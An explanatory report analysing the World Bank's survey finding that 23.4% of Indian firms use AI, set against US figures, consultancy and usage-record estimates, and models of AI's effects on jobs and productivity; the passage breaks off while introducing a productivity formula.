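The Bank reports its results as percentages of firms, but it interviewed establishments, which are single business sites with their own management and accounts. A company with three independent factories could therefore appear three times.

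Sites had to be registered, have at least five workers and have some private ownership. The Bank included manufacturing, construction, trade, transport, hotels and restaurants, information and communication, professional services, travel agencies and some repair businesses. It left out farms, mines, banks, insurers, schools, hospitals and call centres, as well as cooperatives in every industry. Banks and call centres probably use AI more than most businesses, so these omissions don't all bias the result in the same direction.

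Most of India's unincorporated businesses (those not set up as companies) are too small for the Bank's survey, which covers firms with at least five workers. India's statistics ministry counted 73.4 million unincorporated businesses in its Annual Survey of Unincorporated Sector Enterprises for 2023–24, which doesn't cover farming or construction. They had about 120 million workers, an average of 1.6 each. Since every business has at least one worker, at most 16% of them could have had five or more, so at least 61 million were too small for the Bank's survey. The Bank's survey also leaves out farms, and India's Agriculture Census of 2015–16 counted 146 million farm holdings.

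The World Bank estimates that almost 90% of workers in low-income and lower-middle-income countries, a group that includes India, are in businesses with fewer than ten people. More than half of all workers are self-employed. The Bank didn't call any stallholders, tailors or home workshops, though an estimate of AI use across all Indian businesses would depend almost entirely on them.

### Using AI and paying for it

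The first two rows of the table are the Bank's results. The others follow from them, assuming every firm that pays for AI also uses it.

| | India | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use any AI | 23.4% | 42.7% |
| Firms that pay for AI | 3.5% | 23.1% |
| Firms that use AI without paying | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Firms that don't use AI | 76.6% | 57.3% |
| Payers as a share of users | 15% | 54% |

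The "about 75%" of the Indian headlines is the 76.6% of firms that don't use AI, rounded down.

The third row shows that about one firm in five in both countries uses AI without paying for it. The share of firms that use AI is 19.3 percentage points higher in the United States than in India, and the share that pay for it is 19.6 points higher. The difference in payment is therefore large enough to account for the whole difference in use.

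The comparison makes it hard to argue that Indian firms are less willing than American ones to try AI. The gap appears when firms have to pay for it. The free users in the two countries may still be different kinds of firm. Many American firms that now pay may have begun with a free chatbot, and others will have taken their place among the free users.

### How precise the figures are

If the 1,355 firms had been a simple random sample, the usual formula for a 95% margin of error would apply, where *p* is the share and *n* the number of firms:

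margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

This gives a margin of error of 2.3 percentage points for the share of firms that uses AI, or a range from about 21% to 26%. For the share that pays for it, the margin is 1 point, or a range from 2.5% to 4.5%. In a simple random sample, the 3.5% that pay would be 47 firms, too few to split reliably by industry or state.

The real margins of error are wider because the firms have unequal weights. Suppose a country has 9,000 small firms and 1,000 large ones, and a surveyor interviews 100 of each. Each small firm in the sample represents 90 firms, and each large one represents ten. If ten of the small firms and 40 of the large ones use AI, the raw share is 25%, but the weighted share is only 13%, because small firms make up 90% of the country's firms and only half of the sample. One more user among the small firms would raise the estimate by 0.9 points,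 compared with 0.1 for one more among the large firms. The estimate therefore depends mostly on the small-firm interviews, and its margin of error is 5.4 points, compared with 4.7 for a simple random sample of 200.

The Bank's second round of weighting probably makes the weights even more unequal. If the true margins of error were double the simple ones, the share of users could be from 19% to 28%, and the share of payers from 1.5% to 5.5%.

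The gap between the shares of Indian and American users who pay would remain even if the margins of error were doubled. On the simple formula, between 11% and 19% of Indian users pay, compared with 47% to 62% of American users. Doubling the margins widens those ranges to 7% to 23% and 39% to 69%, which still don't overlap.

### The American figures

The figures for the United States come from the same AI survey programme, which also covers Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand. The American sample has only 392 firms, so even the simple formula gives margins of error of 4.9 percentage points for use and 4.2 for payment.

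Non-response is a bigger worry. The Bank's American Enterprise Survey, which ran from May 2024 to April 2025, followed the same rules on size and industry as the Indian one and completed 2,697 interviews, but the World Bank (2025) reports a response rate of only 11.5%. If the 392 firms come from that group, as the Bank's method implies, they agreed to a second interview when most of the firms approached did not take part in the first. They may be better organised than the average American firm and readier to try new software. If so, the 42.7% figure is too high and the gap with India is overstated.

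Other American surveys range from far below the Bank's figure to far above it, so they don't settle the matter. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites Census Bureau data showing that about 18% of firms were using AI at the end of 2025. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* describes a survey that asked firms in several countries the same questions and found that roughly 70% had adopted AI in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

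Some of this spread comes from differences in the samples. The Census Bureau includes businesses with fewer than five employees, which make up more than half of American employers, while the Bank excludes them. Question wording also matters. The Census Bureau revised its main AI questions in November 2025 and began asking about 15 separate business functions (Grundy and Breaux, 2026, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*).

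The Bank's own figures for India and the United States are the best available comparison because the Bank applied the same definitions and size limit in both countries. They are good evidence that American firms are ahead, but weaker evidence that the gap is 19 points. Comparing the Bank's 23.4% for India with the other American figures would be unfair. The Census Bureau's 18% would put India ahead of the United States, while the 70% figure would put India at a third of the American level.

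### What the AI Adoption Index measures

India scores 0.27 on the index and the United States 0.85. According to Basu, the index covers buying AI software, using advanced AI applications and using AI in core business functions. In its notes to the regional report, the World Bank adds that each country's score is a weighted average across firms, which means it scores each firm first and then applies the survey weights.

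Firms must be able to score above 1, so the American average of 0.85 doesn't mean 85 out of 100. Only 42.7% of American firms use AI. If the rest score zero, as they presumably do, and no firm could score more than 1, the American average could be at most 0.427. On the same assumption, American firms that use AI score about 2 on average (0.85 ÷ 0.427), and Indian firms that use it score about 1.15 (0.27 ÷ 0.234).

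American firms are 1.8 times as likely as Indian firms to use AI, and among firms that use it, American firms score 1.7 times as high. Multiplying the two gives 3.1, the ratio between the countries' scores. The gap therefore comes about equally from a smaller share of Indian firms using AI and from those firms doing less with it.

The index could be a simple count of Basu's three items, from 0 to 3, which would fit both countries' scores. More complicated formulas would also fit, such as one that counted several advanced applications separately. The index is unlikely to give one point for any use of AI and one more for each of the three items, because India would then get 0.234 for use and 0.035 for payment. Those already add up to 0.27, leaving nothing for advanced applications or core functions.

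If the index is a plain count, removing payment lowers India's score to 0.235 and the American score to 0.62. Per user, that is 1.0 for India and about 1.45 for the United States, out of a possible 2. American users would still be doing about 45% more with AI than Indian users, but they are 3.6 times as likely to pay for it. The 1.45 is a rough figure because it rests on a guess about the formula. Whatever the formula, payment is part of the index, so a low index score does not independently confirm what the payment figure suggests.

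### Small firms and large ones

The World Bank published its breakdown by firm size as an average for the six developing countries in the programme. India counts for a sixth of that average, although it supplied more than a third of the interviews. "Chatbot" means an interactive tool such as ChatGPT, and "agents or automation" means AI that carries out tasks independently or automates a work process.

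| Share of firms using | United States | Six developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, 5–19 workers | 24% | 17% |
| Chatbots, 20 or more workers | 51% | 27% |
| Chatbots, all firms | 34% | 20% |
| Agents or automation, 5–19 workers | 14% | 8% |
| Agents or automation, 20 or more workers | 42% | 14% |
| Agents or automation, all firms | 24% | 10% |

The American lead is modest among small firms and very large among larger ones. Small American firms are less likely to use chatbots than larger firms in the developing countries. Larger American firms are three times as likely as larger firms in the developing countries to use agents and automation.

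Poorer countries have more small firms, but that explains little of their lower AI use in this comparison. The American averages imply that about 37% of the American firms have 20 or more workers, against about 30% in the developing countries. If the developing countries had the American mix of sizes, their overall chatbot use would rise from 20% to only about 21%. Tiny businesses would make a much bigger difference, but the Bank had excluded them.

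Besides size, the Bank found other differences between firms across the surveyed countries. Firms were more likely to use AI, and to use it in sophisticated ways, if they were productive, had good access to markets and had innovated before. Adopting AI early may itself make a firm more productive, but most of these firms adopted it so recently that their strengths probably came first.

### Whether low payment means shallow use

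The payment figures may mean that Indian firms use AI only occasionally, for tasks such as tidying up a letter with a free chatbot, and don't build it into their work. The figures on agents and automation lend this some support. For every ten firms that use chatbots, about seven use agents or automation in the United States, compared with only five in the developing countries. The Bank describes adoption in developing countries as shallow.

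But a firm can do a lot with a free tool. The Bank found that 21% of Nigerian firms that keep their records mainly by hand use AI, mostly chatbots on mobile phones. Unpaid use is common in rich countries too. European Central Bank researchers found that about two-thirds of European firms use AI but only around a quarter invest in it, according to BingX's *ECB survey*, a brief summary by a cryptocurrency exchange. Investing in AI may involve more than buying a subscription, though.

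Indian users have also had unusual free access to paid AI plans. In late 2025, OpenAI began offering people in India a free year of ChatGPT Go, and the telecoms company Reliance Jio began including Google's paid AI plan with some of its phone contracts at no charge. An owner who took up either offer before the Bank's survey could have been using a paid plan and truthfully said that the firm paid nothing. These offers probably help explain why the Indian figure is so low, though they can't explain all of the difference from the American one.

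Many small Indian firms also buy little software. A study by the Confederation of Indian Industry and the Indian School of Business found that 65.8% of surveyed small and medium-sized firms used AI tools, far above the Bank's figure, but only 21% had customised software or a system for running orders, stock and accounts together, according to Business Standard's *Two-thirds of MSMEs use AI tools, but only 21% deploy biz software* (2026). A firm that has never bought accounting software is unlikely to make AI its first software purchase, even if its owner often uses a chatbot.

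Paying less for the same tools would lower Indian firms' total spending on AI, but not the share of firms that pay, which is what the Bank measured. Cheap plans should raise that share, but AI's high price relative to Indian incomes holds it down. A $20 monthly subscription costs $240 a year, which is about 9% of India's GDP per person and 0.3% of America's. An hour of staff time saved is also worth far less to an Indian firm, so a subscription that saves the same number of hours in Pune and in Ohio could be worth buying only in Ohio.

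Some firms pay for AI without thinking of it as AI. Accounting packages, office software and advertising platforms increasingly include it, and a manager who pays for one of these might well say no when asked about AI subscriptions. This would make the Bank's figures too low in both countries, but probably more so in the US, where firms buy more software. The true gap between the two countries may therefore be wider than the reported one.

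The survey may also miss staff who use their own AI accounts, since the manager on the telephone may not know about them. Allen reports that about 41% of Americans surveyed in November 2025 used generative AI for work, more than twice the Census Bureau's figure for firms. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because most people work for large firms and the Census Bureau counts every firm equally, but use that managers don't know about could explain part of the difference. India may have a good deal of such use as well. The Nation (Thailand)'s *India tops global AI use as adoption surges across workforce* reports a worldwide ranking in which India comes first and the United States stands at 64%.

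If some staff use AI without their managers' knowledge, the Bank has undercounted users, but that wouldn't make Indian use any deeper. If this happened in another 10% of Indian firms, the true share of users would be 33.4%, and the share of users that pay would fall from 15% to about 10%. Most firms in the survey are small, which also limits the problem, because the owner of a shop with six staff usually knows how the work gets done.

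Free tools and low incomes therefore explain much of the difference in payment, while bundled software and hidden use explain little or none of it. Indian firms probably use AI less intensively than American ones, but that difference is likely to be much smaller than the difference in payment. Payment is a better guide to how many firms have decided to adopt AI, because a firm that pays has usually chosen a product and expects it to be worth the money. Very few Indian firms have done this.

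Some Indian companies do use AI intensively. In Deloitte's *Indian enterprises lead global peers in at scale AI adoption across most functions* (2026), 40% of Indian respondents reported significant or full use. But a few hundred large companies could all use AI heavily without noticeably changing the Bank's percentage, because it counts each of them the same as a six-person workshop.

### What firms say would help

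About 72% of Indian firms told the Bank that better digital infrastructure would encourage them to use more AI, and 55% said the same of better tertiary education, according to Free Press Journal. Firms that already use AI make up 23.4% of the total, so even if all of them gave the infrastructure answer, at least 63% of the firms that don't use AI gave it too.

Firms had little reason to say no, because better broadband is useful for many things besides AI and the government or a telecoms company would pay for most of it. A lack of basic connections can't be what stops most firms from using AI. Across the six developing countries, the Bank found that more than three-quarters of firms already used messaging apps, social media and standard office software, and a firm that can send a photograph by phone can use a chatbot. Slow or unreliable connections are a more serious obstacle to advanced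 uses, such as software that has to stay connected to a firm's stock records all day.

Firms across the surveyed countries that had not adopted AI mainly cited a lack of knowledge and high costs. These answers are more informative than the ones about infrastructure because they concern the firm's own decision. High costs could well stop a firm from going beyond a free chatbot, while a lack of knowledge could stop it from trying one at all. A lack of knowledge would also fit with the finding that nearly three-quarters of Indian firms expect little or no productivity gain from AI, since a manager who can't think of a task for AI has no reason to expect a gain.

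Some of those managers may be right about their own firms. In the six developing countries, only about three in ten workers used a computer every day. In a workshop where most of the staff cut cloth or load lorries, today's AI can help with the orders and the accounts, but one person with a free chatbot may be able to handle both.

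## Why other measures of AI use in India disagree

Published figures for AI use in India run from 15.7% to 92%, and most are far above the World Bank's 23.4%. In *Business Growth and Innovation Can Boost India's Productivity*, written for the International Monetary Fund, Finger and Suphaphiphat (2026) say that nearly 60% of Indian firms use some form of AI, well above global averages. In Deloitte's survey, 40% of Indian respondents reported significant or full use, compared with about 28% worldwide. *Is India ready for Agentic AI?*, by the consultancy EY and the Confederation of Indian Industry, a business association, found that 47% of organisations run several generative AI applications. The lowest figure is Microsoft's estimate that 15.7% of working-age Indians used generative AI in the second half of 2025, as reported in The Mainstream's *India ranks 64th globally in AI adoption, Microsoft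 study highlights key trends* (2026).

| Source | Who answered | How many | What counts as use | Result for India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank, March–April 2026 | Managers of registered firms with at least five workers | 1,355 | Any AI | 23.4% |
| Deloitte, August–September 2025 | Senior leaders of organisations that already use AI every day | 200 | "Significant" or "full" use | 40% |
| EY and CII, 2025 | Senior leaders of companies and public bodies | 200 | Several generative AI uses in live operation | 47% |
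| IMF article by Finger and Suphaphiphat, January 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Some form of AI | Nearly 60% |
| Microsoft, July–December 2025, in The Mainstream | Nobody (usage records) | Scaled up to all people aged 15–64 | Any use of a generative AI product | 15.7% |

Timing doesn't explain the differences. The Bank did its interviews after Deloitte, EY and Microsoft had collected their data, and AI use was rising throughout. If all four had measured the same thing, the Bank's figure should be the highest.

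The wording of the questions does not explain the consultancies' higher figures either. The Bank counted any use of AI, while Deloitte and EY used stricter definitions, which should have lowered their figures. The difference must therefore come from the firms they surveyed.

### Surveys that leave out firms without AI

Deloitte surveyed 3,235 senior leaders in 24 countries and included only organisations with at least one AI system in daily use. The 40% is therefore a share of organisations that already use AI. By the Bank's definition, which counts any use, the result would have been 100% in every country, including India.

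Even if Deloitte's 40% applied to all of the 23.4% of Indian firms that use AI in the Bank's survey, only about 9% of Indian firms would be making significant or full use of it. The true share is probably lower, because Deloitte set out to study organisations at the leading edge.

India's lead over the other countries in the survey may still be real. With 200 respondents, the simple margin of error is about 7 percentage points, which puts the Indian figure between 33% and 47%, above the global 28%. A general tendency among Indian executives to overrate their companies presumably doesn't explain the lead, because they rated their expertise lower than executives elsewhere did. *India is racing ahead in AI adoption* (Padmanabhan, 2026) reported that only 4% claimed very high expertise in generative AI, compared with 8.3% worldwide, and that none claimed it for AI agents.

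Answers to other questions show how different the firms in the two surveys are. In Deloitte's published results for India, 97% of respondents expected AI to raise productivity. In the Bank's survey, nearly three quarters of firms expected little or no gain. Only 5% of Deloitte's respondents called infrastructure an obstacle to using AI, but 72% of the Bank's firms wanted better digital infrastructure.

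EY's sample has a similar problem. The press release *India’s AI shift from pilots to performance* (2025) describes 200 organisations in more than 20 industries, including government bodies, start-ups, global capability centres and the Indian arms of multinationals. Top executives and other senior leaders answered for them. Of these organisations, 47% had several AI uses live, 23% were running early pilots, 21% were working on proofs of concept (small tests of whether an idea works) and 10% were extending AI across the business. These four groups cover the whole sample (the shares add up to 101% because of rounding), so every organisation was at least testing AI.

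In the previous edition of EY's survey, 36% of large Indian organisations did not have even a proof of concept, while in the later edition none were in that group. They are unlikely to have all started within a year. A change in the sample or the answer options is a more likely explanation, so EY's comparison of the two editions probably overstates the progress.

Both consultancies sell advice on AI, so they have an interest in showing clients that their competitors are moving ahead with it. EY India's chairman, Rajiv Memani, is also president of CII. This doesn't make the survey answers false, and the results are useful to people who run large companies. But because the surveys cover large companies, neither can show what share of all Indian firms use AI.

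### Large firms and all firms

The share of Indian firms that use AI can be very different from the share of workers in those firms, because most firms are tiny and the few large ones employ so many people. The IMF's *India 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025), its regular review of the economy, found that nearly three quarters of manufacturing establishments with paid staff have fewer than five paid workers, and fewer than 2% have more than 100.

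Suppose an economy has 100 firms. Ninety have 10 workers each, and 20% of these firms use AI. The other ten have 500 workers each, and 70% of those firms use AI.

| | Firms | Firms that use AI | Workers | Workers in firms that use AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 90 | 18 | 900 | 180 |
| Large | 10 | 7 | 5,000 | 3,500 |
| Total | 100 | 25 | 5,900 | 3,680 |

AI use in the same economy can be correctly described by four different percentages. In this example, 25% of firms use AI, but those firms employ 62% of workers (3,680 ÷ 5,900). A consultancy that surveyed only the large firms would report that 70% use AI. If three in ten workers at the firms with AI use it themselves, 19% of all workers are users (0.3 × 3,680 ÷ 5,900).

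The IMF's 60% figure is hard to believe as a share of all firms, given the IMF's own data on firm size. If other industries resemble manufacturing, about 26% of Indian firms with paid staff have five or more paid workers. Even if all of those firms used AI, 46% of the smaller ones would also have to use it for the total to reach 60% ((60 − 26) ÷ 74). In the six developing countries the Bank surveyed, only 17% of firms with 5 to 19 workers used chatbots, and firms with one or two employees are unlikely to use AI at a higher rate.

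The 60% figure therefore almost certainly describes larger companies. Finger and Suphaphiphat don't name the survey behind it, so readers can't confirm this. In February, ETV Bharat's *Indian Firms' AI Use Above Global Average, But Skill Gaps A Challenge* (2026) repeated the figure as the share of Indian companies in general.

A survey's estimate of AI use depends on the industries it samples as well as the size of the firms. In June 2025 the Bank's International Finance Corporation surveyed more than 2,200 companies that it had backed, directly or through private equity and venture capital funds, in over 85 countries. The World Bank's *How AI travels* reports that about 40% of them used AI, including 64% of the technology companies and 16% of the rest. These figures imply that technology companies made up about half of the sample. In an economy where they made up 5% of firms, the same two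 rates would give an overall figure of only 18%. AI use also varied widely by age, from 10% of the companies founded before 2000 to more than half of those founded after 2015.

Firm size can't explain all of the disagreement, though, because the survey by CII and the Indian School of Business covered only small and medium-sized firms, and 65.8% of them used AI tools. One possible reason for the high share is how the firms were recruited. A business association can most easily reach firms that come to its events and read its emails, and those are probably better run and better connected than the average small firm.

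### Trials and regular use

The share of organisations using generative AI in EY's results depends on what counts as use. Nearly all were using it if trials are included, but only 57% had several live uses. That 57% includes the 10% that were extending AI across the business.

Many AI pilots do not reach production. In an EY survey, more than half of respondents said that 10% or less of their pilots had done so. According to the summary of EY's report, nearly half of respondents had moved over 21% of their proofs of concept into production, but the report's chart of the answers shows that only 19% had moved more than 20%, while nearly half had moved more than 10%.

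International surveys show the same drop between first use and full use. In its annual Economic Survey, the Government of India cites a 2025 survey of 1,993 organisations worldwide by the consultancy McKinsey, which found that 88% used AI in at least one business function. Of those users, 7% had fully deployed it, or about 6% of the whole sample.

The Bank's 23.4% includes firms that use AI at any frequency, so it too must include some that are only experimenting. Its figure for regular use would be even lower.

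### Executives and employees

Surveys of employees produce the highest figures. Boston Consulting Group found in 2025 that 92% of Indian workers use AI regularly in their jobs, according to The Nation (Thailand). The *Policy and Economic Report* (2026) from FIPI, India's petroleum industry federation, cites research by the payroll company ADP, which found that about 80% of Indian employees used AI several times a week and 41% nearly every day.

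These percentages can't apply to the whole workforce. India has roughly 600 million workers, so 92% would be about 550 million people. Microsoft's figure, 15.7% of roughly a billion working-age Indians, comes to about 157 million users, including students and people without jobs. Even if they all had jobs, they would be only about 26% of the workforce. More than 40% of Indian workers are in farming, and few of them are likely to have answered a survey about AI at work. Both surveys presumably cover office workers, or at least people who are easy to reach online.

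For office workers, employees' answers may be more accurate than those of managers, who don't see all the AI their staff use. The two groups' answers differ mainly because one manager has to answer for a whole firm. In the NBER study of four rich countries, executives asked about their own habits reported about 1.5 hours of AI use a week, and a separate group of about 3,000 American employees reported 1.8.

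### People and firms

Microsoft counts people who use AI for any purpose, including students who ask a chatbot about homework. The Bank counts firms, so a 200-person factory is one user even if only the accountant has ever opened a chatbot. The share of people who use AI can therefore rise while the share of firms that use it stays the same, or vice versa.

Much of the AI use in India is outside work. OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* (2026) classifies about 35% of Indian messages as work-related, slightly more than the 30% worldwide. People aged 18 to 24 send just under half of all Indian messages, compared with about a third worldwide. Many of them must be students.

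OpenAI's user numbers come from different records than Microsoft's estimate but are roughly consistent with it, which makes the estimate more credible. India had more than 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in February, according to *ChatGPT crosses 100 million weekly users in India* (2026), an India.com news report. That is about 10% of the working-age population, if most of the users are of working age. Microsoft's 15.7% should be higher because it also covers other chatbots and includes people who used one only occasionally.

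A national average hides large differences between places. Business Today's *India's AI growth story has a gap* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that ten cities with less than 10% of India's population have nearly half of its AI users. People in those cities are therefore about nine times as likely to use AI as people elsewhere. If the same split applies to the 100 million weekly ChatGPT users, about a third of people in the ten cities use it each week, compared with about 4% of people elsewhere. An executive in Bengaluru and a shopkeeper in a small town in Bihar could therefore give opposite accounts of AI use in India, each accurate about the people they know.

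Microsoft's newer edition, *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), puts use at 17.8% of working-age people worldwide and 15.4% in the Global South, its term for developing countries. Its printed ranking covers only the top 25 economies, all well above India's level, but it also lists the 15 economies where use had grown fastest since the first half of 2025. The slowest of these had grown by 24.6%. India's share was 14.2% in the first half of 2025 and it isn't on the list, so its share in early 2026 can't have been much above 17.7%. If India gained 1.3 points from late 2025, as the Global South did, its share was about 17%.

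### What usage records miss

People forget what they have used, and executives guess about their staff. Usage records avoid both problems, but they have gaps of their own.

Microsoft starts with anonymised records from its own products, then adjusts for people's access to devices and for use on mobile phones (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Diffusion*). The phone adjustment matters more for India than for most countries, because relatively few Indians have fixed-line broadband and most go online by phone. For example, if the computer records implied 50 million Indian users and Microsoft assumed two phone-only users for each, the total would be 150 million, or 15% of working-age people. If there were actually three, the true total would be 200 million, or 20%.

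The records also cover only certain AI websites and apps. They leave out AI features inside other software, such as office programs and company systems (Our World in Data, *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools*, 2026).

AI companies' records are more detailed, but each covers only that company's customers. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, analysed about a million conversations from one week in November 2025. India accounted for 5.8% of them, second only to the United States, but ranked 101st of 116 countries for use per working-age person. Programming and other software work made up 45.2% of the Indian tasks, the highest share of any country. Four states with large technology industries or business centres accounted for more than half of Indian use. The Claude figures are therefore a much better guide to AI use by Indian programmers than by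 Indian firms.

Anthropic also publishes a usage index, which compares a country's share of Claude use with its share of the working-age population. A country scores 1 if its use per working-age person matches the world average. India scored 0.27 in 2025 and 0.28 in the March 2026 edition, according to Business Today's *India ranks low on Claude usage* (2026). The score barely changed because Claude use in India grew about as fast as in the rest of the world.

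Anthropic reports that 51.3% of Claude use in India is for work, while OpenAI reports 35% for ChatGPT. The companies may classify conversations differently, but much of the gap is probably because programmers favor Claude. Both figures are poor guides to how Indians as a whole use AI.

OpenAI's figures leave out much of the business use that the Bank was trying to measure. *Signals individual data* (2026), which now runs to September 2026, ranks countries by ChatGPT messages per person. It covers only accounts managed by individuals, not companies, and excludes the coding tool Codex. A large Indian company that bought ChatGPT for all its staff would appear in a survey of firms but not in these data. OpenAI began publishing usage data for individual countries in August, with *From asking to doing* (2026). These data should eventually let researchers track India's use each quarter.

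Usage data are also easy to misread. Rediff's *India's Use Of ChatGPT 4 Times Global Average* (2026) took its headline from a much narrower finding. OpenAI had found that Indian subscribers to two of its paid plans used ChatGPT's data-analysis tool about four times as much as the global median. Most Indians who use ChatGPT don't pay for it, and those who do are likely to be professionals with a particular need for such tools.

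### The same disagreement in rich countries

Estimates of AI use among American firms also vary widely. The NBER study "Firm Data on AI" found that 69% of firms in four rich countries used AI, ranging from 59% in Australia to 78% in the United States. The Bank's American figure is 42.7%, and the Census Bureau's is about 18%. The three American estimates date from roughly the same period, but the highest is more than four times the lowest.

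The NBER study surveyed nearly 6,000 chief executives and finance managers about any current use of AI technology, which covers much more than chatbots. The most common use was generating text with language models, at an average of 41% of firms across the four countries. The World Bank found that 34% of American firms use chatbots. These figures are much closer than 78% and 42.7%, which suggests that much of the disagreement is over what counts as AI. The comparison is loose, because the American share may well be higher than the four-country average.

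Comparisons between India and the United States are more reliable within a single survey. In the Bank's survey, American firms are 1.8 times as likely as Indian firms to use AI. Microsoft estimates that 28.3% of working-age Americans and 15.7% of working-age Indians used AI in late 2025, also a ratio of 1.8. The exact match is a coincidence, but two very different methods both show the United States well ahead across the population as a whole.

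India comes out ahead only in surveys of narrower groups, such as Deloitte's survey of companies that already use AI and Boston Consulting Group's survey of workers. Both results can be true, because India's leading companies and office workers may use AI at least as much as their counterparts elsewhere but make up a much smaller part of the country.

### Which measure answers which question

The Bank's 23.4% is the best available figure for the share of ordinary registered firms that use AI, because the Bank drew a random sample and included firms without AI. A government deciding whether small manufacturers need help should start with this figure.

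Deloitte's and EY's surveys are more useful to a large company that wants to know how far its competitors have gone with AI. Deloitte's comparison with other countries is more useful than its 40% figure alone, because it applied the same entry rule in every country. The IMF's 60% figure isn't a safe basis for any decision until someone identifies the survey it came from.

Microsoft's estimate is the best guide to how many Indians use AI at all, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's records show what their own users do with it. None of these sources measures the share of India's workers who use AI in their jobs. Measuring that would require a household survey that included farm labourers, street traders and the self-employed, with questions about how often they use AI and for what.

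## Estimates of the effect on jobs and productivity

The World Bank estimates that 14% of Indian workers hold jobs that AI can complement, and that AI could add 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points a year to growth in labour productivity (output per worker) over the next decade, webindia123 reported. Both figures come from models, and neither measures an effect AI has already had in India. The 14% describes the kinds of jobs people hold, and the productivity range depends on assumptions about how many firms will use AI and how much they will gain from it.

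### Sorting jobs by exposure and complementarity

Press coverage of the India report doesn't explain how the Bank arrived at 14%, but it probably used the method of its October 2025 report on South Asia, which scores every occupation on exposure and complementarity. Exposure is how much the skills an occupation needs overlap with what generative AI can do. Complementarity is how far people are likely to remain essential in the occupation.

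The World Bank (2025) took its exposure and complementarity scores from earlier research. To measure exposure, Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans asked people how closely ten uses of AI, such as translation and image recognition, relate to 52 human abilities, such as understanding speech or using the hands precisely. They averaged the answers for each occupation, giving more weight to the abilities it needs most. Carlo Pizzinelli and colleagues at the IMF scored complementarity from job features such as face-to-face contact, how serious mistakes are and how long training takes.

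The table works through the method with invented scores and only three abilities. The percentages show how much each ability counts in each job.

| | AI's relevance | Call-centre agent | Doctor | Farm labourer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using language | 0.9 | 70% | 40% | 10% |
| Reasoning | 0.8 | 20% | 40% | 10% |
| Using the hands | 0.2 | 10% | 20% | 80% |
| Exposure | | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Complementarity | | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.20 |

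The agent's exposure is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.81. If the cut-offs are 0.6 for exposure and 0.5 for complementarity, the agent and the doctor both have exposed jobs, but AI complements only the doctor. A chatbot can explain a refund policy as well as most agents. It can also suggest a diagnosis, but the doctor still has to examine the patient and take responsibility for any mistake. The labourer's exposure is too low for complementarity to matter.

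The last step is to apply the scores to a labour-force survey, which records the work each household member does. If a survey of 1,000 workers found 30 agents, 20 doctors and 950 farm labourers, 5% of workers would have exposed jobs, including the 2% whose jobs AI can complement. The World Bank's *South Asia Development Update* (2025) divides each region's jobs into the same three groups.

The World Bank set its cut-offs at the median scores across 583 occupations, so a job counts as exposed if AI is more relevant to it than to the typical occupation. By definition, about half of all occupations count as exposed, however capable AI is. Only about 22% of South Asian jobs do, because so many people in the region farm, build, sew or carry things.

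The 14% figure is a poor guide to how many people will use AI or how many could benefit from it. It includes doctors even if their clinics have no computer, and it presumably excludes the Telangana farmers who saved money with AI weather forecasts, because farm work has low exposure to AI.

The scores also rest on descriptions of American jobs. An accountant in a small Indian town may spend much of the day working with paper ledgers and visiting clients, and so have less use for AI than an American with the same job title. LIRNEasia, a think tank in Colombo that reviewed these methods, cautions that AI's effects depend on local infrastructure, regulation and the amount of informal work (LIRNEasia, 2026). ICPP, a policy centre at Ashoka University, matched Indian labour-force data to two exposure indices, partly to check whether its results depended on the choice of scores.

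### Why the job shares differ

The World Development Report estimates that generative AI could automate 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and 14.2% in high-income countries, according to Business Today (2026). AI could complement 16.2% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and, according to NDTV (2026), 18.7% in high-income countries.

Neelkanth Mishra, an executive director on the World Bank Group's board, said in an interview that slightly more than 4% of jobs in India were at risk, compared with the mid-teens in most developed markets (Times of Oman, *Only 4% of Indian jobs at risk from AI disruption*, 2026). These numbers are close to the report's two averages, so Mishra may have been applying the average for developing countries to India.

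The investment bank Goldman Sachs has much higher figures because it left out farming. Prokerala's *Nearly half of India's workforce could benefit from AI as productivity tool* (2026) gives the bank's ranges.

| Source | Whose jobs | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank, October 2025 | South Asia | Above-median exposure | About 22% |
| World Bank, October 2026 | India | AI can complement the job | 14% |
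| World Development Report 2026 | Low- and middle-income countries | AI can complement the job | 16.2% |
| World Development Report 2026 | Low- and middle-income countries | AI can automate the job | 4.5% |
| Neelkanth Mishra | India | At risk of disruption | Slightly above 4% |
| Goldman Sachs | India, outside farming | AI is likely to complement the job | 42–48% |
| Goldman Sachs | India, outside farming | Meaningful risk of substitution | 8–12% |

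If farming employs 45% of Indian workers and AI neither substitutes for nor complements any farm jobs, Goldman's range for substituted jobs falls to 4–7% of all jobs, close to Mishra's figure. Its range for complemented jobs falls to 23–26%, still well above the Bank's 14%, so Goldman must have used a less strict definition of a complemented job.

The Bank's own figures are also not fully consistent. India has most of South Asia's workers, so its exposed share should be close to the region's 22%. Subtracting the 14% with high complementarity leaves about 8% in exposed jobs with low complementarity, twice Mishra's figure. A job can be in that group because people are less essential to it than to the typical occupation, even if AI can't yet do most of the work. Out of roughly 600 million workers, 4% is about 24 million and 8% is about 48 million.

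Differences between countries come mainly from the mix of jobs. Rich countries have more clerks, bank staff and administrators, which explains most of the gap between 4.5% and 14.2% in the share of jobs open to automation. IANS put the figure for rich countries at more than a third, which is probably wrong. *AI could help developing countries reduce inequality* (Roy, 2026) reports that jobs in rich countries are more than three times as likely to be open to automation, which matches the ratio of 14.2% to 4.5%.

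### From tasks to productivity growth

The Bank's range for India depends on how quickly AI spreads and on complementary investments. Coverage of the report doesn't include the equations, but the World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) describes how economists generally make such estimates. They break the economy into tasks and multiply three numbers:

productivity gain ≈ share of tasks affected × share of those where firms adopt AI × saving per task

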